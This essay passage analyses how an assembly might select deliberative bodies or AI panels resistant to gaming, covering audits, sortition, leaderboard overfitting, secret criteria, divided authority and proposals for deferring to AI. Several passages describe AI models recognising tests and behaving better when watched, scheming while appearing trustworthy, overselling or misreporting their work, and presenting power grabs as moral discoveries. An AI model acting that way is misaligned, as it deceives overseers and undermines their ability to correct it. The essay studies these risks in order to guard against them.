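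Close elections require larger audit samples. According to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026), the sample grows with 1/margin² for ballot-polling audits and with 1/margin for comparison audits. At a 5-point margin, a polling audit would require about 2,400 ballots and a comparison audit 119. For Florida, where the margin was 1.24 points, *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) gives 96,608 draws for an older polling method and 46,563 for a newer one. But most elections aren't that close. Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues calculate in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) that with a 5% risk limit, a 1% sample would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the 2016 US presidential result in 42 states, if the reported margins were correct.

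All of this depends on an accurate paper trail. If someone swapped the ballots before the audit, or left a few boxes off the manifest, the auditors could follow the procedure correctly and still confirm the wrong winner. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* therefore pairs the statistics with a compliance audit, which checks whether the paper trail is accurate enough to rely on.

The closest equivalent to a paper ballot for a deliberative process is a dated record of its work, such as drafts, transcripts, briefing papers and payments. Each of the founding assembly's ten bodies could deposit these records with an outside archive as it worked, and investigators would later open a sample chosen by dice. Suppose a body claims that in all 1,000 of its past cases it heard witnesses before drafting its conclusions. If the claim is false for 50 cases, investigators who open the records of 59 cases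 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If it is false for only one case, their chance is about 6%. Small samples work for most elections because altering a single ballot can't change the winner, but a body with power over an AI system could do great harm with a single corrupt decision.

People also nearly always agree on which vote a ballot records, but they don't agree on how good the deliberation in a transcript is. An audit can therefore check a body's claims about what it did, but not how well it reasoned.

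A panel of AI systems can commit itself more fully than a human committee, whose members can change their minds or resign. The panel's operator can hand over a frozen copy of its models and instructions. The assembly then draws the trial questions at random and runs the copy itself, so the operator can't generate 10,000 answers in private and submit the best. The assembly can also check that the copy it tested is the one it appoints. But a frozen model may still recognise the trial and behave better than it would after being appointed.

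### Drawing lots

A lottery doesn't depend on appearances, so nobody can win one by rehearsing. The Republic of Venice relied on this when choosing its head of state, the doge, from 1268 until the republic ended in 1797. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2020) describes the ten rounds of the process as follows.

| Round | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot, from the Great Council | 30 people |
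| 2 | Lot | 9 of them |
| 3 | Vote, with 7 of the 9 approving | 40 people |
| 4 | Lot | 12 of them |
| 5 | Vote, with 9 of the 12 approving | 25 people |
| 6 | Lot | 9 of them |
| 7 | Vote, with 7 of the 9 approving | 45 people |
| 8 | Lot | 11 of them |
| 9 | Vote, with 9 of the 11 approving | 41 people |
| 10 | Vote, with 25 of the 41 approving | The doge |

Molinari thinks the aim was to stop a family or clique from planting its own candidate. Suppose that, in the late rounds, one faction gets 27 of its supporters, or 60%, into the group of 45. The next lot picks 11 of the 45, and the faction needs nine of those 11 to choose the final 41 by itself. Its chance of getting them is about 9%. Otherwise, it has to find names that the other side can accept. A briber faces the same difficulty, since most of the people worth bribing in one round have no say in the next. Randomized reviewer assignment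 at conferences uses the same idea. Venice also kept the voters in seclusion.

Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) conclude in *Electing the Doge of Venice* that the election procedure gave minorities some chance while favouring popular candidates, and that it offered "some resistance to corruption of voters". The procedure did nothing for anyone outside the Great Council, which was open only to noble families. Drawing lots can stop one faction from taking over a group, but it can't protect outsiders from an interest the whole group shares.

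#### Citizens' panels

Because most people decline to join a citizens' assembly, organisers invite a large random sample and ask the volunteers to describe themselves. An algorithm then draws a panel that meets quotas for age, education and so on, which gives volunteers a reason to lie about themselves.

Suppose a panel of ten must include exactly five people without a degree, and the pool has 95 graduates and five non-graduates. The non-graduates are certain of a seat, while each graduate has about a 5% chance. A graduate who pretends not to have a degree becomes one of six people competing for five seats, which raises their chance to 83%. No algorithm that treats the six alike can prevent this, because the quota requires five of them to be chosen. Organisers could ask for documents, but some panels also balance political views, which nobody can document.

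With many overlapping quotas, the algorithm has more freedom, and the choice of algorithm matters. A popular one, Leximin, makes the lowest chance of selection in the pool as high as possible. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) shows that Leximin is highly manipulable. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) explains that Leximin raises low chances without regard to high ones, so someone who guesses which identities it needs can make their own selection certain. An alternative, Minimax, keeps the highest chance as low as possible, which resists manipulation well but often leaves many volunteers with no chance of selection.

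Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which in its main version minimizes

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

Goldilocks divides the highest chance of selection by the average, divides the average by the lowest, and chooses the lottery with the lowest sum. If the average chance is 10%, a lottery with a highest chance of 40% and a lowest of 5% scores 4 + 2 = 6. One with a highest chance of 30% and a lowest of 4% scores 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, so it is the better of the two. When the pool contains plenty of people with each combination of features, a group of *c* liars among *n* volunteers can raise a member's chance of selection by at most an amount proportional to √*c*/*n*. Recruiting ten times as many volunteers therefore cuts that limit to a tenth, if the number of liars stays the same. On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks did nearly as well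 as Leximin on fairness and nearly as well as Minimax on resisting manipulation.

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, instead make every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. This resists misreporting as well as any method can, under certain assumptions, and makes the result as hard as possible to predict, so a briber doesn't know whom to approach. Their algorithm handled 78 of 86 real selection problems, but it gives some volunteers a very low chance.

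The public also needs to see that the organisers haven't rigged the draw. In some assemblies, organisers publish a numbered list of about 1,000 possible panels and then pick one live with a lottery machine. Volunteers can work out their own chances by counting the panels they are on. This checks the draw but not the quotas. *Federated Assemblies* (2025) points out that organisers can manipulate a panel by choosing which features to balance.

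#### Research grants

Several research funders now have reviewers reject weak proposals and then pick the winners from the rest by lottery. Once a proposal is good enough to enter the lottery, polishing it further does not improve its chances.

The lottery has also changed who applies. At the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, and about 60% now pass the quality threshold. Thomas, Barnett and Emond found an especially large rise among Asian and British Asian applicants in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation ...*. This is welcome if capable people used to assume they would lose. But a contest that anyone has a fair chance of winning may also attract more people who want the prize for bad reasons.

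*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that these threshold lotteries can fund a proposal and reject a clearly better one. They also concentrate the pressure to game on borderline cases. If 60 proposals qualify for 20 grants, the last mark needed to qualify raises an applicant's chance from zero to one in three. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) proposes a lottery in which a small change in score produces only a small change in the chance of winning. If the same rise were spread evenly over 20 marks, each would add less than two percentage points, but an applicant who could fake all 20 would still gain as much as before.

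A lottery also lets the selector find out whether winning makes a difference. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among shortlisted applicants since 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, treated the draw as a randomized trial and followed 88 winners and losers for nearly four years on average. A contest can't provide this comparison because its winners already differed from its losers.

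#### Leaders chosen by lot

In *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, Berger, Osterloh and colleagues tested whether how leaders are chosen affects how they behave. They put 864 students into groups of six and gave everyone a general-knowledge quiz. In a third of the groups, the top scorer became the leader. In another third, a lottery picked the leader from the top three, and in the rest it picked from all six. The leaders then chose how to share out money. The most selfish option gave the leader 370 units and each follower 10, and the fairest gave everyone 210.

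Among leaders who had overestimated their quiz scores, 11 of the 28 who won outright chose selfishly, compared with three of the 25 selected by the mixed method and six of the 17 selected by pure lottery. Berger and colleagues conclude that an element of luck keeps overconfident people humble. But the other leaders showed the opposite pattern. Four of the 20 who won outright chose selfishly, compared with ten of the 23 selected by the mixed method. Each method selected 48 leaders in total, and 15 of the top scorers were selfish, compared with 13 from the mixed method and 14 from the pure lottery. The experiment therefore gives a selector little reason to expect the mixed method to produce less selfish leaders on average, unless most of the candidates are overconfident. The mixed method also produced less competent leaders, who beat their followers by about 3.5 quiz questions, while the top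 scorers beat theirs by almost seven.

In *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2024), teams of three solved puzzles under a manager who was either picked by lot or the person keenest to have the job. Teams with the keenest managers did 0.1 standard deviations worse. In a simulation based on the same data, choosing managers by their scores on a test of allocating resources did better than the lottery, and beat choosing the keenest by 0.7 standard deviations. The test has right answers, so an unskilled manager can't pass by sounding thoughtful, but a skilled manager with bad intentions could still pass.

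The founding assembly could draw lots among its ten bodies. This would work better than a contest if the bodies differed more in how much they gamed the contest than in quality, and the worst bodies gamed it most. But if four of the ten are power-seeking, the lottery has a 40% chance of picking one of them, and an organisation that secretly runs three of the bodies has three times the chance it would have with one. Lots are safer when they pick individual people from a population that no entrant controls, because an entrant can create new bodies much more easily than new citizens.

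### Rationing feedback

An entrant that can take a hidden test repeatedly can learn to pass it from the scores alone. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how this happens in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit predictions and a leaderboard shows how well these match the hidden answers.

A team that knows none of the answers to a hidden test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions can still raise its score by submitting 1,000 sheets of random answers. About half of the sheets score slightly above 50% by luck, and the team then answers each question the way most of those sheets did. Its score rises to about 61%, though it would still get 50% on new questions. With *k* submissions and *n* hidden questions, this attack inflates the score by an amount that grows like √(*k*/*n*).

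Their defence, the Ladder mechanism, publishes less. If a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, the team sees its new score, rounded. If it doesn't, the leaderboard repeats the old one. With a margin of one point, a team whose submissions score 62, 62.4, 61 and 64.2 would see 62, 62, 62 and 64. The random sheets now reveal almost nothing, because few of them beat the record, and each one that does makes the next improvement harder. The error in the best score shown is then at most about

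(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

apart from a constant. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises this bound by only about 13% in the example, whereas the damage from the attack on an ordinary leaderboard can grow about 30 times before scores approach their maximum. The Ladder also did no harm to honest teams when Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real contest, since the rankings hardly changed.

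The mechanism has two weaknesses that matter for choosing between deliberative processes. A team can open several accounts, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder is also designed for a single score, but a selector may want to compare bodies on several criteria, such as fairness, accuracy and speed. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that with enough criteria, the test must again grow like √*k* instead of log *k*. They also attacked four sets of AI benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions. The attacker came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials when feedback covered several criteria, and in 49% when it covered only the overall score. They do not settle how often ordinary development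 causes this, and they cite a review of more than a hundred real contests that found little severe overfitting.

A related method, the reusable holdout, lets entrants ask many questions about hidden data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe it. Applied to the founding assembly, it would work like this:

1. A body works on public practice cases, while the assembly keeps a second set hidden.
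2. The body asks how well a method performs.
3. If the method does about equally well on both sets, the assembly returns the practice score, which the body already knew.
4. If the results differ by more than a threshold, the assembly returns the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the assembly stops answering.

The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden cases, as long as the two sets disagree fewer than roughly the square of that number of times. But the guarantee requires many hidden cases even for a few questions. By the formula that Dwork and colleagues give, answering ten questions to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a limit of one disagreement, takes about a million hidden cases. Answering a million questions takes only about 2.8 million. *A Rademacher Complexity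 Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* (2019) also criticizes the large sample sizes, and adds that the user has to fix the number of questions and the limit on disagreements in advance.

An assembly with a hundred trial cases should probably give each body one attempt and no marks until the end. This prevents bodies from learning the quirks of particular cases, but it doesn't stop gaming that needs no feedback. For example, a body that already knows judges reward a gracious change of mind can script one on its first attempt.

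### Keeping the criterion secret

Hiding the questions is the least controversial kind of secrecy. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-2, a small and outdated model, achieved leading scores without any real ability after being trained on public test questions. Secret questions prevent this cheating, and the selector can publish them afterwards so everyone can see they were fair.

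The assembly could also publish a pool of 500 questions and roll dice to pick five after the bodies have committed themselves. A body that had scripted answers to 50 of them would have about one chance in 120,000 of being asked only those, but with AI help it might script all 500.

Hiding the marking scheme reduces accountability much more. A losing body can't show that the judges misapplied a scheme it has never seen, and the delegates can't tell whether somebody wrote the scheme to suit a favourite. Secrecy can also make gaming worse, because a leak to one of the ten bodies would give it an advantage over the rest, and the power-seeking bodies have the most reason to pay for a leak.

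A compromise is to write several complete marking schemes before applications open, seal them, and pick one by rolling dice after the trial. The assembly would then publish them all, so delegates could check that each scheme was reasonable, and nobody could have chosen one to suit the results. The bodies would have to prepare for every reasonable scheme, which is closer to preparing to deliberate well. But the people who wrote the schemes would still know what was in them, and a body could rehearse whatever the schemes were likely to have in common.

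Selectors that run a contest every year can change the criterion each time, so that last year's tricks no longer help. But this makes it harder for honest entrants to plan, and it gives people a reason to seek control over how the criterion is changed. The founding assembly holds only one contest, so it can't use this defence.

### Making the prize smaller

The other defences try to make gaming harder. A selector can also reduce what an entrant gains by winning, so that weaker checks are enough to deter gaming. In the earlier deterrence example, faking a trial cost 10 units and the penalty was 50. With a 30% chance of catching a fake, the assembly would deter a power-seeking body if the job were worth less than about 36 units. But winning honestly cost the capable body 40 units, so it wouldn't apply either. The assembly would have to make honest work cheaper or subsidise it, and impostors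 would try to claim the subsidy.

Venice made the office of doge less worth winning, as well as complicating the election. According to History Walks Venice's *The Doge*, the oath that limited a new doge's powers grew from about a dozen pages to more than 300, and the city imposed councillors on him. A historical introduction published by Fordham University describes the doge as having "much magnificence, but little real power". Berger and colleagues cite research that contrasts Venice's stability with the civil wars of Genoa, which began mixing lots with elections much later. This contrast is weak evidence for either defence, because Venice used both and the two cities differed in other ways. Weakening the doge also moved power to the councils, where an ambitious family could seek it, though it would need many allies to control them.

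#### Short terms

Université Paris-Dauphine's *Assignment # 3*, a teaching exercise on the Venetian system, notes that terms in offices other than doge could be very short. Short terms limit how much a bad winner can do before the next selection, but they require more selections. If each selection has a 10% chance of picking a power-seeking body, the chance of picking at least one over ten terms is 65%. Short terms may still be a good choice when the damage depends on how long the body stays in power, because ten short terms then do no more harm on average than one long one. They are a very bad choice if a single term is long enough for the winner to make itself permanent, as it might be for a body that controls an advanced AI system. Frequent contests also leave an honest body less time to work and give it more reason to care about appearances.

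#### Divided authority

The assembly could appoint three bodies and require some or all of them to agree. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being power-seeking, independently of the others.

| Bodies that must agree | Chance that power-seeking bodies can act alone | Chance that they can block everything |
|---|---|---|
| One, with no others appointed | 20% | 20% |
| Two of three | 10% | 10% |
| Three of three | 0.8% | 49% |

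Requiring unanimity makes takeover very unlikely, but it gives a single bad body a good chance of blocking decisions until the others meet its demands. Which risk is worse depends on what happens without a decision. Deadlock may be tolerable if the AI system stays switched off, but if the system is already running and needs correcting, a bad body's veto could be as dangerous as a takeover.

These figures also hold only if the selected bodies are independent. If the assembly picks the top three scorers from the same trial, a trick that fools the judges for one may well work for all three, and the three winners may be secret allies. Picking one body by score, one by lot and one by its forecasting record would make this less likely, because an entrant would have to beat three different methods.

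The bodies could instead work in parallel, each answering the same questions without seeing the others' answers. When one gives a very different answer, the assembly knows what to investigate. Running several processes costs more, though the extra cost is much lower for AI panels than for human ones. If every AI panel uses the same underlying model, agreement among them is weak confirmation. Somebody also has to decide what to do when the bodies disagree, and that person becomes the main target for anyone trying to control the outcome.

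#### The power to revoke

The most direct way to reduce the prize for winning is to keep the ability to take it back. This requires someone other than the winner to control something the winner needs, such as the AI system's computers or the keys that authorise changes to it, because a legal right to dismiss the winner does little if the winner can ignore it.

Authority that expires automatically is safer than authority that lasts until someone ends it. Suppose dismissing the winning body takes a majority vote of 100 delegates. The body can stay in power by bribing or frightening 50 of them, or by preventing the meeting. If its authority instead lapses each year unless 67 delegates vote to renew it, preventing the meeting would end its power. But 34 delegates could then remove a good body, or threaten to do so unless it does what they want.

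All of these arrangements slow decisions down. Three bodies take longer to agree than one, and a body that may lose its authority in a few months can't easily carry out a ten-year plan. In an emergency, delay may cause more harm than a bad decision, so most divided systems let someone act alone for a while. A power-seeking body then has a reason to declare emergencies and keep them from ending. The assembly could limit emergency powers to actions that others can undo, such as pausing the AI system, and reserve changes to the system's values for the slow procedure.

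## Is choosing a good process easier than specifying good values?

The founding assembly could avoid judging deliberative processes by cancelling its contest and writing down the values it wants the AI system to act on. But the delegates disagree about values, and even values they all accepted might be wrong. Many past societies would have confidently written down values that almost everyone now rejects. If the assembly instead empowers a process that will find out what is good, it doesn't need to know the answer beforehand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of approach *indirect normativity*, and the long reflection is the most ambitious version of it.

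People can describe a fair trial, in which the judge has no stake in the result and both sides see the evidence, without knowing whether the defendant is guilty. The assembly hopes to recognise good deliberation about values in the same way, and the example of courts suggests that it could.

### An exchange on LessWrong

On 25 December 2022, Thane Ruthenis published an essay attacking this hope on LessWrong, a discussion site where people often debate the risks of AI. Ruthenis (2022), in *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, supposes that researchers have learned to point a powerful AI at any goal they like, and asks who will choose the goal. (An "exfohazard" is information that does harm if a large part of society knows it.)

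One plan the essay criticises starts with "strawberry alignment", the ability to make an AI carry out a limited task, such as producing one strawberry, without causing a catastrophe. Someone would then use such an AI to stop dangerous AI research worldwide, giving humanity time to work out what it wants. People on LessWrong call stopping the research a *pivotal act* if a single institution does it. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* contrasts this with a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each make part of the change.

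Ruthenis objects that if an AI can't tell a utopia from a hell, humanity as a whole has to recognise which values are fit to impose forever. The essay puts the risk of a permanent dystopia at more than 90% but gives no calculation.

In the comments, Jack O'Brien asked why people couldn't use a simple process of open dialogue that valued truth and individual agency, with a contract to take power away from AI-controlled drones at the end. Ruthenis, who appears to have written the reply, asked how anyone would give power to that process rather than to ones that "Goodhart for whatever metric we're looking at", and why people couldn't just tell an AI to build a utopia if they could define truth and individual agency well enough for it to act on them.

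O'Brien called this a fair point, admitted forgetting that AI systems might game the reflection, and "probably" agreed that a pivotal act followed by a long reflection is about as difficult as solving alignment. But O'Brien added that making an AI that helps people clarify their values is about as hard as making one care about any simple, specific thing. If so, the hard part is getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all, and fully describing a utopia might still be much harder than describing a good process.

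### Testing the premises

The argument against O'Brien has four premises.

1. To give power to a truth-seeking process, someone must be able to tell it apart from processes that only seek power.
2. They can do this only with a metric that entrants can game or with a robust definition of qualities such as truth and individual agency.
3. If they use the metric, power will go to a process that games it.
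4. If they have the definition, they could specify a good outcome just as easily.

If all four are true, choosing a process is either unsafe or pointless.

A lottery can hand out power without anyone having to tell the processes apart. But a lottery is only as good as the people in it, and Ruthenis thinks most people's preferences are unsafe to impose on the future, since hardly anyone has thought seriously about what is good for the universe. Anyone who agrees won't want a lottery. Another commenter found Ruthenis's view too dark, replying that most people want good things for humanity in the abstract.

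A selector has options besides a gameable metric and a robust definition of good deliberation. Investigators who open sealed records at random can catch a body lying about its witnesses without defining truth. A selector can also list specific failures, such as bribed members or suppressed evidence, and exclude any body that shows them. These checks are much harder to game than a judge's impression, but they don't protect against a body that deliberates honestly until it has power and then stops.

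A gameable metric also won't necessarily give power to a process that games it. In the earlier bell-curve example, even a heavily gamed score could be better than drawing lots. But if the choice is irreversible, a moderate chance of picking an impostor may be enough reason to reject the metric.

The most interesting of the four claims is that a good definition of the process would make the process unnecessary. But we can define a fair trial without knowing who is guilty, and someone still has to hold the trials to find out. Ruthenis could reply that an AI that understood fair trials could hold them itself or predict how they would end. He expects that an AI told to build a utopia will "either know what we really mean, or help us figure it out". But helping people figure out what they mean is a deliberative process, so in that case the supposedly direct instruction depends on an indirect one.

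The essay's own way of measuring difficulty helps to show what the disagreement is about. Ruthenis treats alignment as encoding preferences into an AI bit by bit, so that a more complicated goal takes more bits. Some of those bits are needed for any goal. Even "create a strawberry" has to include not murdering anyone to get one. Call this shared part *s*, the extra bits for describing a good process *p*, and the extra bits for describing a good outcome *u*. Then

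difficulty of specifying the process = *s* + *p*

difficulty of specifying the outcome = *s* + *u*

Suppose *s* is 10,000 and *p* is 500. If *u* is 1,000, the outcome is less than 5% harder to specify than the process, and O'Brien was right to concede. If *u* is 50,000, it is nearly six times as hard. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real values. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligent AI would be difficult to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to obey. That is a reason to doubt that "build a utopia" is easy to specify, but it may make "protect open dialogue" hard to specify too.

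Specifying the outcome also involves a selection problem, because somebody has to be chosen to write the specification. Ruthenis would choose a small group of philosophically educated altruists, probably from the LessWrong community, but admits that this sounds like a supervillain's plan. The argument is that gaining power corrupts people more than holding it does, so people who gained it in an unusual way might be safe. But philosophical learning and altruism are signals of quality, and once people know that these signals lead to absolute power, displaying them becomes just another way to seek it. Ruthenis accepts that power-seekers could take over this community as easily as any other group, and gives this as another reason not to advertise how much power is at stake. The essay also mentions a billionaire associated with effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with the community, who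 had recently turned out not to be "conventionally nice".

### Good enough to correct later

A selector may not need a definition of a good process if it can compare two processes fairly well and reverse its choice later. Suppose it must choose between a good body and a power-seeking one, and picks the good one 70% of the time. If the choice is final, the power-seeking body has a 30% chance of ruling permanently.

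Now suppose the selector chooses again every year, making an independent comparison each time, and the power-seeking body has a 1% chance of making itself permanent in any year it holds power. The risk of a permanent takeover is 0.3% a year, or about 3% over ten years. The comparison is no better than before, but choosing again every year cuts the ten-year risk to a tenth.

If the power-seeking body has a 20% chance of making itself permanent in each year of power, the annual risk is 6%. The cumulative risk passes 30% in the sixth year, so the selector would have done better to choose once and stop. Even with the lower figure, the cumulative risk passes 30% after about 119 years, and a long reflection could easily last longer than that.

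Repeated choice is therefore safe over long periods only if the annual risk keeps falling. If it starts at 6% and halves every year, the total risk never exceeds about 12%. A reflection could start with a crude comparison and still end well if the good bodies use their time in power to improve the comparison and make takeovers harder.

### Separating deliberation from competition

In 2021 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, suggested a way for people to reflect without first agreeing on a single process. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want, but they would have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage. Christiano proposed that each instead delegate the competition to an aligned AI system, which would make money, fight if necessary and keep its owner safe. Alice and Bob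 could then think at their own pace and later tell their systems how to use the influence those systems had gained.

This proposal requires much less of an AI than recognising truth. Alice's system has to protect her, avoid manipulating her, and follow her instructions when she is ready, but it doesn't have to know what is good or which way of reflecting is best. People would stay in charge of their own reflection, using whatever kind they preferred. Christiano expects many of them to choose slow, familiar kinds, with norms changing gradually over generations.

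Alice needs other people's arguments to deliberate well, but when she talks to Bob, he can present facts selectively and play on her fears. Christiano accepts that persuasion is part of both deliberation and competition, and offers no fully satisfactory solution. Alice and Bob could think separately for a very long time, or agree to ban certain kinds of manipulation. In either case, Alice's AI needs a way to decide which conversations are safe.

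Suppose all the members of a cult say that they freely prefer their leader's guidance. If their AI systems accept this, the leader controls the members' share of the future. If the systems intervene, they need a test of free choice, and the leader will coach the members to pass it. The AI systems are now selecting a deliberative process, and someone can game their criterion of "whatever reflection people prefer."

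Competition can also decide the outcome before deliberation finishes. If Alice and Bob take years to agree while their AI systems compete at full speed, one of the two people may become vastly more powerful and lose interest in compromise. Christiano suggests that they could agree early not to learn who is winning until they have settled their terms. This might work for two people who trust whoever withholds this information.

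Competition also has some benefit. Christiano worries that without it, a community with terrible habits of reasoning could keep its resources indefinitely and spend them on something insane. As one remedy, he considers restricting what people can do until they meet a reasonably high standard of competence. That standard would be a selection criterion with a large reward for meeting it, so everyone who wanted the restrictions lifted would study how to pass.

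Wei Dai, a longtime writer on these problems, was more pessimistic in the comments. Dai suggested that people may deliberate as well as they do only because competition forced them to. On this view, the intellectual habits of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest or because societies adopted them to keep up. Dai also compared beliefs to clothes. If people choose beliefs partly to impress one another, standards of reasoning may drift as fashions do, with nothing to correct them once competition ends.

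Dai expected the future to lose more than half of its potential value to bad deliberation. Christiano guessed a loss of 10% from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. Neither estimate is based on data. Dai admitted having no direct evidence that standards of reasoning can decline permanently, and Christiano saw little sign of it. Dai's account of history is plausible, but competition tests beliefs only by whether they help people win. A country may lose a war because it is wrong about metallurgy, but it may benefit from being wrong about slavery.

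Most of the risk in Christiano's first 10% comes from people locking in a mistaken view before they have thought enough. He leans towards restricting some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible. This would let people correct their mistakes later, which the repeated comparison above depends on, but somebody would have to decide which commitments to forbid.

### AI systems that make themselves more trustworthy

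AI systems could supply the steady improvement that repeated choice requires. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how this might happen. Deferring here means letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, handling outside dangers and making strategic decisions. Humans would keep control of long-run questions of value, such as how to govern Earth.

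The hope is that imperfect first systems, if they are aligned, wise and competent enough, will build successors that are more so, and that those will do the same. Redwood calls the range of starting points from which this works the Basin of Good Deference. It thinks a well-chosen first generation with a small or moderate lead (such as one month) over other dangers has perhaps a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. But it warns that deferring in a rush would be hugely risky, and it is unsure how hard the basin is to reach.

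Suppose we could rate an AI system's trustworthiness from 0 to 100, and that systems above 60 build successors rated 5 points higher, while those below 60 build successors rated 5 points lower. If the first system's true rating is 80, a test that is off by 10 points does no harm. But the same test can't distinguish a system rated 62 from one rated 58, even though their successors end up at opposite extremes. A basin therefore makes small errors matter less when the first system is well inside it, but much more when it is near the edge.

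The process of improvement does not help with a system that has a true rating of 30 but behaves like an 80 while people are watching. Redwood sets this case aside, mostly assuming that someone else has dealt with scheming and anything else that would make tests of behaviour misleading, including models that recognise a test. This is a sensible way to divide up research, but it leaves out most of the founding assembly's problem, because the process of improvement begins only after somebody has picked an honest entrant.

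Redwood's one defence that applies to the selection itself is to defer to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. It expects weaker systems to be less likely to scheme, and they are easier to check and have a harder time seizing power. But rival projects may not wait, so the chosen systems have to stay capable enough to handle outside threats while keeping their successors trustworthy. Redwood thinks keeping successors trustworthy could take anywhere from negligible effort to ten times the effort spent on capabilities. The systems may not know how much effort is enough, because trustworthiness could be harder to measure than to improve.

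We also have reason to doubt AI systems' reports of their own progress. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems overselling their work, playing down problems and claiming to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large tasks that software can't easily check. Making the next generation wiser is such a task, so a system could report success, and even look successful to its human overseers, while each generation got slightly worse.

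People would also have to choose whom the systems obey. Redwood wants the systems to remain *corrigible* to, meaning they accept correction from, some group of people or human-run structure, and gives part of the US government as an example. Any such group would hold power as valuable as the founding assembly's, and the plan leaves open how to choose the group.

### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

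A more radical proposal is to have AI systems decide the questions of value as well. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest post by a pseudonymous blogger for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems could be more virtuous than people and make better decisions, fast enough for a period of very rapid change. It also argues that these systems should keep reflecting on and revising their values, because people today are probably making moral mistakes as serious as those of earlier societies.

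The AI systems would look for moral truths and act on them if they exist, and otherwise act on a compromise between people's values. Suppose that, on reflection, half of humanity would want to maximise total welfare, 30% would give priority to people who already exist, and 20% would count only lives above a certain quality as worth adding. The AI systems would then decide as a parliament with seats in those proportions would. The post also suggests that humans keep control of the solar system while AI systems direct the use of more distant resources.

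Bentham's Bulldog would wait until the systems had met six conditions:

- strong evidence that they aren't scheming
- skill at philosophy
- willingness to change their values
- stable preferences
- great intelligence
- a good record on less important decisions, such as running a company

These are reasonable things to want, but a selector would judge most of them by signs that an entrant could learn to produce. To test skill at philosophy, the post proposes benchmarks and a survey asking professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at it than the best humans. Philosophers can't look up the right answers, so a system could do well in the survey by being persuasive. A power-seeking system could also fake a change of mind, or run a company honestly until people trusted it with more.

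The post compares a human veto over wise AI systems to a beginner's veto over the moves of chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Anyone can check that Carlsen wins, but Bentham's Bulldog accepts that ethics doesn't seem verifiable in the way many other subjects are, and leaves most of that problem to a later piece. The post's proposal is to ask the systems whether they have discovered a real moral truth or merely something they approve of, once people are confident of their philosophical ability. The proposal therefore depends on the test that gave people that confidence.

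An honest system could still end up with terrible values after reflection. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* points out that when people say training made the language model GPT-3 more aligned, they mean roughly that it became friendly more often. They aren't predicting how its values would change over a long period of reflection. A selector who tests the current behavior of ten systems could pick the friendliest and learn little about which would end up with the best values.

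The post's remedies for power grabs include an international project to build the systems, and handing over decisions only when AI systems from several leading companies agree on a plan, with investigators looking for collusion. A narrow interest would then have to sway all of those systems. But someone would have to choose the companies and the investigators, and systems trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes. The post also favors making an early handoff reversible through a legal process, but that would work only if people still controlled something the AI systems needed.

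How good the test has to be depends on what is at stake. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the future people would drift into without a handoff is worth less than a tenth of one run on a reasonable moral compromise. Suppose the compromise is worth 100 and the default 10. If a failed handoff produced a future worth nothing, handing off would be the better bet if its chance of success were above 10%. If failure produced something as bad as the compromise is good, worth −100, the chance would have to be above 55%. The post asks for much more confidence in alignment than 10%, unless the alternative is worse. But anyone who accepts its guesses about the default, and doesn't think much about futures worse than extinction, could persuade themselves to support a handoff on very weak evidence.

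Bentham's Bulldog rejects the safer-looking arrangement where AI systems advise and humans decide, arguing that people would ignore the advice that mattered most. If the systems concluded that wild animal suffering called for drastic action, most people probably wouldn't care. This may be true, but a sincere conclusion that nearly everyone rejects can look just like a mistake or a pretext. A power-seeking AI could present a seizure of resources as a moral discovery, and people who had accepted the case for handing decisions to AI would already have a reason to discount their own objections.
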